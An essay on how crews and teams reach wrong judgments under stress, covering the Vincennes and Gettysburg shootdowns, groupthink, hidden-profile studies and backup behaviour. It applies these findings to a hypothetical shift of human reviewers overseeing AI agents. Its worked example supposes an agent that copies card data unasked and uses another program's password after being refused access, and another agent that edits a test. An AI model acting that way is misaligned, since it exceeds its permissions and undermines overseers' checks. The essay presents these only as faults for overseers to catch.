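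He had reasons to expect one. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July, so meeting an airliner was not unusual.

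The investigators also raised a simpler possibility, that someone confused distance with altitude. As the aircraft approached, its distance fell from 15 miles to 10 while its altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" over a noisy circuit could have taken the miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator may have given only the distance or mixed up the two numbers on his readout.

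Some of the crew's memories of the airliner's altitude probably came from after the launch. The ship's air control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators matched to the wreckage falling through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Others recalled the same altitude from moments before the launch.

### The argument about track 4474

Rogers rejected the idea that stress had led his crew to see a descent. Dotterway's (1992) thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, written with Rogers's cooperation, gives another explanation. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The nearby frigate USS Sides had entered the same aircraft as 4131, and when Aegis matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 without alerting the operators. Another ship then happened to give the free number, 4474, to a US Navy A-6 attack plane over the Gulf of Oman. A British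 ship's data link brought that track into the Vincennes's system.

Rogers says he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. In his account, an operator typed the old number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and so read out data for the A-6, which was descending and gaining speed.

The tapes partly support this explanation. At 10:22 a fire-control operator spent five seconds with track number 4474 selected, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385. The match in speed is hard to dismiss, and Dotterway treats the selection as the key to the false reports.

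But the tapes also show 4474 leaving the system 40 seconds later, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, which is roughly when the altitude reports to the captain first went wrong. The A-6 could explain why somebody thought he saw a descent at 10:22, but the coordinator could not have been reading its data in the final half-minute. The published evidence includes no testimony from the fire-control operator, so we don't know whether he told anyone what he saw. The investigators ruled out a data-link mix-up only for the number 4131, which leaves open whether someone typed 4474.

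Rogers also quoted a Navy medical team that thought it "highly implausible" for five or more people to share the same misperception. If five people each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a climb for a descent, all five would do so about once in three million times. But the crew members were listening to one another, and Crowe noted that it was not clear that those who supported the coordinator had reached their conclusion independently. At least two men also recalled the transponder's Mode III code as 6675 when it was 6760, which suggests a common source.

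Cox now presents the track-number explanation as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article on the dispute, calls it one possible explanation, and Roberts thinks we may never know. Their caution seems right. Both explanations could be true if someone briefly saw the A-6's data and mentioned a descent, and the coordinator then heard what he expected. But the reused number can't explain the F-14 label, which the crew had applied two minutes earlier.

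### The view from USS Sides

The USS Sides was about 18 miles away and shared data with the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, he judged it no threat because it was climbing and flying slowly, his check for radar signals found none, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship.

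When Carlson heard that Rogers meant to shoot, he went through the evidence again and then began to doubt himself. He thought Rogers must know something he didn't, because the Vincennes had a better radar and an intelligence team, and he said nothing to Rogers.

Two of Carlson's crew on the Sides recalled identifying the contact as a regular airline flight and telling the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the Vincennes had fired its missiles. He later said that if the two men had come forward, he might have told Rogers that the contact looked like a commercial aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson had judged it to be an airliner, but in his own account Carlson says only that he thought it was harmless.

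Carlson is not a neutral witness, because in 1989 he publicly criticised the Vincennes as too aggressive (Los Angeles Times, *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). But he accepted some of the blame for having kept quiet, and the investigators' timeline supports his description of what the Sides could see.

Carlson's crew had an easier task. They were not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was due to pass them at a distance, but it was heading almost straight for the Vincennes. Their calmer reading shows that the available data allowed a different conclusion, though not that they would have reached it aboard the Vincennes.

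### Asking who has looked

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. The automated altitude was right, unlike the automated position that the Royal Majesty's officers trusted, but the people between the radar and the captain replaced it with a wrong one. The case is still a poor argument for trusting machines in general, because Aegis measured the altitude from outside the aircraft, while an AI agent's summary is the agent's own account of its work. For the night shift, the closest equivalent to the radar altitude is the list of changed files from the system that stores the code.

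If four reviewers tell the lead that an agent is deleting customer records, but three of them are repeating what the fourth said, the lead has only one observation. She can check by asking who has the list of changed files open and having that person read out the latest entry. She can also pause the agent while she asks, which usually does little harm. Rogers could not pause the aircraft, which was approaching at about six miles a minute.

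This evidence comes from a single accident, which investigators studied because it ended so badly. It shows that a capable crew with accurate sensors can convince itself of a false picture, but not how often crews do so or how often the same rules and screens led to the right decision. The causes also can't be separated, because the gunfight, the rearranged watch, the missing altitude and the stationary gate all affected the same people in the same seven minutes. To learn how much stress contributes on its own, researchers have to vary it while keeping the team and the equipment the same.

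## What stress and the wish to agree do to a group's judgment

Some of the research on how groups like the Vincennes crew come to share a wrong judgment began with groupthink, Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions caused by the wish to agree. Janis, a Yale psychologist, set out the theory in 1972, drawing mainly on histories of American foreign policy. One of his cases was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers backed a landing in Cuba that failed within three days. One adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, had objected in writing but kept quiet in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence.

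### Janis's theory

Janis's main condition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members like one another or value belonging to the group. He thought cohesion became dangerous in a badly organised group. Such a group hears few outside opinions, has no methodical way of weighing options, and has members with similar backgrounds and a leader who pushes a favourite plan. Stress adds to the danger, especially when members have recently failed at something and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

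He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and dismiss their opponents as weak or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some of them shield the leader from unwelcome information.

The group then makes some or all of seven mistakes. It considers too few options and too few of its aims. It doesn't examine the risks of the plan it prefers or reconsider plans it rejected early. It searches poorly for information, pays most attention to the information that suits it, and makes no plan for what to do if its choice fails.

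### Does cohesion do the harm?

Janis mostly chose decisions that had ended badly, and someone who knows the outcome can find signs of conformity in almost any meeting. He did compare these failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected that his theory of groupthink was too deterministic and ignored much of the setting in which real groups work.

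In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory of groupthink by having people rate historical accounts of government decisions on a standard set of statements. Faults in a group's organisation and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not. Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. In 1977, Flowers found that groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when the leader invited discussion, and that cohesion made no difference. In 1985, Leana also found that directive leaders did harm, but members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of other groups.

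Cohesion may still do harm when a group is also at risk of looking bad. In experiments by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, cohesive groups facing that risk made the worst decisions. The kind of cohesion may matter too. In a 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, liking one another tended to go with worse decisions and commitment to the task with better ones.

Familiarity can even help when group members hold different information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a detective case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues. But when each member had unique clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to add up their opinions.

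Nearly all of this evidence comes from political histories or studies of students, and researchers have seldom measured groupthink in teams at work. Of the conditions Janis proposed for groupthink, the leader's behaviour has the most support and cohesion the least. A company worried about groupthink on its night shift would therefore gain little by breaking up a friendly team, and would do better to ask the lead to speak last.

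### Losing sight of the team

Psychologists established long ago that stress narrows attention. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, proposed that this narrowing makes team members think less about the team and its common task, and more about their own part of the work.

Their experiment supported this. Stress weakened team perspective, team perspective predicted how well teams performed, and the effect of stress on performance became much weaker when the researchers adjusted for team perspective. As a hypothetical example, if stress lowered teams' scores by ten points on average, but stressed and unstressed teams with the same team perspective differed by only three, the loss of perspective would account for the other seven. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the finding that stress weakened team perspective, because the adjustment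 is statistical. Something else, such as confusion about the task, could have lowered both perspective and performance.

A night-shift reviewer might handle three failing agents correctly but forget to tell the lead that they fail in the same way, and her own record would still look fine. Addressing criticism to the whole team instead of to one member may help. In a dissertation on teams under stress, Ellis (2003) found that this reduced the effect of stress on how members allocated information among themselves.

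### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also settle on a wrong answer when nobody is under stress or afraid to object. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though the four members together had all eight.

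When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the information was divided among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did, even though the students knew that other members might have facts they lacked. Discussion didn't correct the error. In the groups where the divided information favoured B, support for him rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read beforehand.

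Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average, the group will hear three of A's four bad points and 2.4 of his eight good ones, so A, the best candidate, will sound like a poor one. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, because people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current favourite.

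Researchers call such a task a hidden profile, because members can find the best answer only by combining facts that they hold separately. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), they found that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of its unshared information the group brought out, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion concentrated on that information. These correlations account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in quality. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, from the same meta-analysis, that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information.

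Repeating what everyone knows does less harm than leaving out facts that only some members know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, reached the same conclusion with three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decision was. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also blame too little pooling of information.

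A group may still reach the wrong answer after its members have shared every fact. In an experiment that Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt report in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people first received the misleading part of the information and then read a record of a discussion that included all of it. They hardly ever found the right answer. People give more credit to facts that fit the view they already hold. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation suggesting that this bias alone would make almost half of all groups fail.

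In these experiments, the researchers choose which facts everyone knows and make sure that those facts are misleading. In many real decisions, the facts everyone knows point to the right answer. The experiments therefore show how poorly groups recover when shared facts mislead them, but do not measure how often that happens.

### Agent 57 copies some records

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a small hidden profile in which three people judge two candidates with nine attributes each. The night shift could easily face a similar problem. Suppose agent 57 starts copying customer records into a new folder at three in the morning, and the lead and three reviewers must decide whether this is a fault or normal work.

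| Who knows | Facts | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Engineers scheduled a data move for tonight; the agent made a similar copy last week; its tests pass | Normal work |
| Payments reviewer only | The copy includes card numbers; nobody asked for the folder | Fault |
| Accounts reviewer only | The scheduled move ended at two; it covered different records | Fault |
| Search reviewer only | The system refused the agent access twice; the agent then used another program's password | Fault |

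Six of the nine facts suggest a fault, but each reviewer knows three reasons to think the copying is normal and only two reasons to doubt it. The lead knows no reason to doubt it. The facts are not equally important, and the borrowed password should settle the matter if the search reviewer mentions it.

None of the experiments involved people overseeing AI, but the cause of the groups' errors is probably present on the night shift too, because reviewers who each oversee a separate set of agents also see different facts. Unlike Stasser and Titus's students, who had to hand in their papers before the discussion, the reviewers can go back to the log.

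### Habit and central control

Stress can also change who makes the decision. According to the threat-rigidity thesis, people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, leave control to fewer people, and fall back on the response they know best. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, based the thesis on a review of earlier research, without new data. A practised response is often the right one, as when a crew fights a fire the way it has drilled. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) places the danger in crises that are new or unusually large, where the old response may not fit.

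A later experiment put 27 teams of three to work on a complex planning problem. Some teams believed the oxygen level might drop while they worked, though it never did. Those teams took in less information and discussed less, their leaders became more controlling, and their members coordinated with and supported one another less. This is good evidence for the thesis, partly because the work was demanding. Kamphuis (2010) points out that earlier experiments often used simple tasks in which members hardly depended on one another, such as judging which of two patterns contained more white.

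But *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) found that stress made both leaders and other members more receptive to what others told them. The two results are compatible if leaders under threat take over the decision but still listen. But they conflict with the simplest version of the thesis, in which a threatened leader stops taking in information.

Evidence about whole organisations is harder to interpret. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises research by Clark Gilbert, who found that a sense of threat leads managers to put money into a new problem but also to hold more tightly to their routines. After an alarming incident, a company might similarly hire more reviewers but give them the same summaries to read. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Old Habits Die Hard* that, over more than four decades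 of such research, studies have often strayed from the theory's core arguments. They want researchers to establish which kinds of threat make organisations rigid.

### Hutchins's simulated groups

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used computer simulations to study how communication affects a group's interpretation of events. Each member of a simulated group is a small network whose units stand for hypotheses about the situation. Compatible hypotheses strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other, so the network settles on one of two consistent interpretations. Once it leans towards one, evidence for the other has less effect. Members communicate through links between their networks, so one member's confidence in a hypothesis raises or lowers another's.

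Hutchins's networks have many units, but a single number for each person is enough to show the main effect. Let x be a person's view of agent 57, from −1 (certain that this is normal work) to +1 (certain that it's a fault). In every round,

new x = 1.2x + e + c × m

where e is the evidence the person sees in that round, m is the average view of the others, and c is the strength of communication. If the result goes beyond −1 or +1, it stops there. The factor 1.2 makes a view strengthen itself.

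Suppose the copying really is a fault, and the log gives everyone a little evidence of this each round, so e is 0.1. All four people start out thinking the copying is probably normal.

| Person | First view | After 15 rounds alone | After 5 rounds of talking from the start (c = 0.3) | After 15 rounds alone, then 7 of talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewer | −0.2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Accounts reviewer | −0.3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
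| Search reviewer | −0.4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lead | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The three reviewers eventually reach the right answer when they work alone, and only the lead fails to. If they talk from the start, all four become certain of the wrong answer.

For a person alone, x changes by 0.2x + 0.1 in each round. This is positive as long as x is above −0.5, so the evidence can overcome any first view weaker than that. If four people share the same view and talk, x changes by 0.5x + 0.1, which is positive only above −0.2. The evidence is the same, but each person now also counts the others' first guesses as further support. Hutchins also found in his simulations that when communication was strong from the start, groups were more prone to confirm their first interpretation than their members were alone.

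Talking after a period of separate work has the opposite effect here, because by then three of the four have views that reflect the evidence. But this group needed 22 rounds to agree, compared with five for the group that talked from the start. If the copying had been normal, that group would have been both right and fast.

Trust has a similar effect in larger simulated groups. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes simulations by Glinton and colleagues in which only a few members could see the evidence, which was sometimes wrong, and the rest relied on their neighbours. Suppose a member starts undecided and wants to be 80% sure before taking a side. If he considers his colleagues 85% reliable, one message will convince him, but if he considers them 60% reliable, he will need four that agree. Beliefs didn't spread at all when trust was very low, but when it was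 very high, large waves of agreement were frequent and a single reading could set one off.

Simulated members follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so these results show what could happen in a human group, not how often it does. Something similar can happen in real markets. *Making better decisions in groups* describes how a trader who is unsure of an asset's value may reasonably assume that other buyers know something, and buy too. The price can then rise far above the asset's value.

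### Keeping first opinions private

If each person writes down a judgment before the discussion, early guesses can't influence one another, as in a blinded check. But writing down a preference is not enough. The students in Stasser and Titus's study all did so privately before they talked, and most of the groups whose information was divided among members still chose the wrong candidate.

It seems to matter more that people exchange facts before preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe work by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know what the others preferred, compared with 28% when they did. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded if they began with the facts and 7% if they began with their preferences. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura, 2021)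 cites another experiment by the same two researchers, with success rates of 55% and 22%. The benefit is large, but close to half of the groups failed even in the better case.

On the night shift, each person could spend two minutes writing down what they know about agent 57 and then what it probably means. The lead would have everyone read out the facts first and the opinions afterwards, so the group would hear about the borrowed password before anyone said "it's just the data move".

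### Real and appointed dissenters

The private notes would also show whether anyone disagrees. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task with four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when all of them were wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better still if one member favoured the right candidate.

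Stasser and Titus had expected the same result but did not find it. They arranged the information in 18 of their groups so that some members would favour B and others C. One of these groups never reached a decision, and the others chose A no more often than the groups whose information consistently favoured B. The later experiment was much larger and deserves more weight, but the earlier one suggests that disagreement may not help when members are arguing over two wrong answers.

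When nobody disagrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured view. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues assigned each member of a group a different candidate to argue for. The groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, but their decisions were no better.

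Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared the two kinds of dissenter in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an appointed devil's advocate, probably because everyone knows the appointed dissenter doesn't have to be convinced. If the search reviewer's notes show that she already suspects a fault, the lead should ask her to make the case. The lead should appoint a devil's advocate only if none of the four disagrees.

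### Starting again with other people

Janis recommended giving the same question to several independent groups, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. People who had formed a view from partial information hardly ever changed it after reading everything, while 67% of Stasser and Titus's students who read everything at the start preferred the best candidate before any discussion. A second team could likewise benefit from starting with the full information, if it works from the agent's log and the list of changed files rather than from the first team's summary, which contains only the facts that team selected.

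The original team can also imagine that its decision has already turned out badly and list the reasons. Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of this in two studies, and groups given a hiring problem shared more information and made better decisions. This exercise takes less time than bringing in a second team, but the people doing it have already formed a view.

Each method takes reviewers away from their other agents, which normally send each of them 75 requests an hour. The durations below are guesses.

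| Method | Added delay | Reviewers' time | Requests that arrive meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers write private notes, then read out the facts | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | About 23 |
| The same three hear an appointed dissenter | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | About 38 |
| The same three imagine that the decision failed | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | About 19 |
| Two other reviewers start again from the log | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 50 |

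The private notes take little enough effort to use whenever several people must judge the same agent. A second team makes sense when a mistake would be serious and the first team is unanimous. The lead should pause agent 57 before starting either one, because the agent could finish copying the card numbers in twenty minutes.

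## How team members correct one another

Private notes and second teams take minutes, and a team on shift may not have that much time. When a colleague is about to make a mistake, somebody has to step in at once. Researchers use the term "backup behavior" for noticing that a teammate is mistaken or overloaded and stepping in.

Suppose the payments reviewer is about to approve a change that will charge some customers twice, and the accounts reviewer could stop her. He has to notice the mistake, judge that it matters enough to interrupt her, and say so. She then has to take in what he said and withhold her approval. If each of these five steps works 80% of the time once the previous ones have worked, the correction succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). One weak step also limits the result, so if he speaks up in only 30% of the cases where he should, the pair can't correct more than 30% of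 such mistakes, however good the alarms are.

### Where a correction can stop

Several of these steps failed in the shootdown of Flight 655. The captain of USS Sides kept his doubts to himself. Two of his crew told an officer about an airliner, but the officer didn't recall hearing them. The captain of the Vincennes acknowledged the same suggestion, but nothing changed.

Airline pilots have had similar trouble correcting one another. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor a colleague properly or to challenge a mistake. The sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often pilots correct one another successfully.

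People find it harder to object to a mistake when the person making it has more authority. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told them to give a drug at twice the maximum dose printed on the bottle. All but one were ready to give it when the researchers stepped in. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew well and let them consult colleagues, only two of 18 went ahead. The chance to consult colleagues probably helped, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the experiments also used different drugs and were eleven years apart.

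Stepping in also has drawbacks. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) found in *Harmful Help* that members of laboratory teams who gave a lot of help neglected their own tasks. Those who received a lot of help did less of their own work on the next task. The accounts reviewer has 25 agents of his own, so he can't also check everything that the payments reviewer approves.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own side

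The US Navy uses the term "forceful backup" for correcting a colleague firmly, and its investigators found too little of it when a US cruiser shot down a US jet over the Red Sea. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in one jet ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

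Two systems should have identified the jets. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded signal that only friendly aircraft can answer. Link 16 is a data network through which friendly aircraft report their identity and position. Marine Corps Times reports that both had been failing for weeks. That evening Link 16 was down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shots. The crew nevertheless believed both systems were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown".

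According to The Washington Times (2025), one reason for the false belief was that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

The fault mattered because an aircraft that doesn't answer is suspicious only if the equipment works. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and hostile ones never answer. If the IFF misses one friendly aircraft in 100, an aircraft that doesn't answer has about a 1% chance of being friendly. If it misses half of them, the chance is 33%, but the operator's screen looks the same.

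The ship's crew also knew little about what the rest of the strike group was doing. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. That evening, the strike group reassigned some of the returning jets to hunt drones, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. One strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment should have lasted longer than two days, because they had hurried through a list and never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

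### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

The strike group's staff got their first sign of trouble at 23:25 Greenwich time, when their lawyer noticed a friendly marking on what the crew had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread, but the strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the ship on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

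The Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 23:26, so a faster order could at best have prevented the second launch. The rest of the delay was still dangerous, because the crew was also tracking a third friendly aircraft. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The Navy released its findings in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group as causes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes more of the report. The investigators wrote that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but "failed to apply formal forceful backup". They thought the admiral should have stopped the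 second shot. They blamed the captain most and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team "was unable to help him regain it".

The Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions in this report, which Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes as the most heavily redacted of four about the same deployment. The public therefore doesn't know which watchstanders had the decisive information, or whether anyone in the room recognised the jets and kept quiet. The remedy depends on this, since a crew whose members stay silent needs different training from one whose captain doesn't listen.

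The public record doesn't show that the Navy fired the captain over the shootdown. He left the ship on 30 January 2025, and *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that the Navy said the change of command was on schedule.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers, published a more detailed account months before the report came out, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which relies on unnamed sources. He writes that one operator had earlier received a friendly reply from the jet, but the crew lost track of the jet while a helicopter landed and then identified it as a missile. He says another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. In his account, someone on the carrier also said over the radio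 that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to react. TWZ reports that the helicopter landing did reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The investigators have not publicly confirmed the radio call or that either operator had identified the jet as friendly. If Eyer is right, several people had noticed the mistake, and the correction failed at the later steps.

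The Vincennes's radar measured the airliner's climb correctly, but people replaced the reading with a wrong one. The Gettysburg's crew made nearly the opposite mistake by relying on identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that no longer identified aircraft reliably. The Navy later found the same problem on other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives.

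### Repeating a message back

A repeat-back is a simple way to make sure a colleague has heard a message. The receiver repeats it, as the recorder on the Palau did with each bearing, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tried this with hospital laboratory staff who phoned in test results (*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, 2004). In 822 calls, the repeat-back exposed 29 errors, or 3.5%.

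Repeating a message back catches mishearing, but it doesn't catch a message that was false to begin with. The Vincennes crew could have repeated "F-14" perfectly and still misidentified the airliner. The method also depends on the sender listening to the repeated message, which people tend to stop doing when it is almost always right.

When a lead asks a team to restate an order, a missing reply can be as useful as a wrong one. If the lead had asked all eight reviewers to write back what the two o'clock freeze order covered, the payments reviewer, who had missed it, would not have answered, and the lead would have known to call her. Asking for replies in their own words would also have shown that another reviewer thought the freeze covered only new changes.

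### Telling the next shift what is broken

Hospitals have studied handovers closely because doctors on a new shift must take over patients they haven't met. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after junior doctors adopted a standard handover called I-PASS. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then sums it all up aloud.

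Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so another change in those months might explain part of the improvement. But there was little change in harm that nobody could have prevented, which suggests that the patients weren't simply healthier. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so a company that copies only the form shouldn't expect the same result.

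On the Gettysburg, the crucial item was about the ship's equipment, and a handover that covered only the aircraft would have left it out. The night shift could adapt the method by starting with its monitoring tools. At ten in the evening, the outgoing lead might hand over the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not working | The payments dashboard stopped updating at 19:40. All 25 squares still show green. |
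| Unreliable | The alert for deleted files failed twice this evening. It has worked since 21:10. |
| Use instead | The payments reviewer reads the list of changed files every ten minutes. |
| Agents to watch | One search agent is using a three-day-old copy of the data, so some of its tests will fail harmlessly. Agent 88 edited a test at 17:00, and nobody has reviewed its repair. |
| Orders in force | None. |
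| Halt control | The evening lead keeps it until the night lead confirms in the log that she has it. |
| If things get worse | If the list of changed files stops updating too, pause all payments agents. |

The team discusses the broken dashboard first so that the new shift doesn't trust its green squares. The night lead explains the entries back in her own words. The payments reviewer listens because she will have to work without the dashboard. To check the unreliable alert, someone deletes a harmless test file and the team sees whether the alert goes off, which is better than just asking whether it works.

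If reading the list of changed files takes two minutes each time, the payments reviewer will spend 12 minutes an hour on this substitute. She normally has 22.5 minutes an hour left after answering requests, so she will have 10.5 for everything else. The lead may have to pause some of her agents until the dashboard works again.

### Teaching a team to correct itself

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed team training and tested new displays. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) analysed one of the programme's experiments, which trained teams in a simulated combat information center to recognise signs of stress in themselves, communicate better and change how they coordinated as pressure rose.

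The researchers expected the best teams to offer information before anyone asked for it. One way to measure this is to divide the number of messages team members send by the number of requests they receive. If the reviewers send the lead 30 messages in an hour and she makes 10 requests, the ratio is 3. If she makes 20 requests, the ratio falls to 1.5.

Entin and Serfaty (1999) reported in *Adaptive Team Coordination* that teams trained in this way improved and did better than a control group. Sperry found that the best teams had better teamwork skills than the others and more confidence in their tactical action officers. They also felt they had a heavier workload, perhaps because looking out for teammates is extra work. The confidence is hard to interpret because a team that is doing well has good reason to trust its leader.

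Sperry also describes an earlier experiment in which teams made more errors when they were repeatedly told their leader's current view of the situation. This is another reason for the night-shift lead to hear the reviewers' facts before giving an opinion.

The Navy's programme also developed a debrief that the team leads. After an exercise, an instructor keeps the discussion on track, but the members find their own examples of good and bad teamwork, looking at how they shared information, how clearly they spoke, how they backed one another up and who took the lead. Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2008), in *Guided Team Self-Correction*, found that Navy teams debriefed this way worked together better and got better results than teams whose instructors took them through events in order.

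Debriefs seem to help in other settings as well. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people. On average, those who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a normal distribution, someone in the middle of the debriefed group would do better than about 75% of those who held no debriefs.

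The US veterans' health service trained operating-room staff to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debrief after it. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that hadn't yet. Deaths per 1,000 operations a year fell from 17 to 14 (18%) in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 (7%) in the others.

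The researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for such factors. But the training combined several measures, so the study can't show how many patients survived because a nurse contradicted a surgeon.

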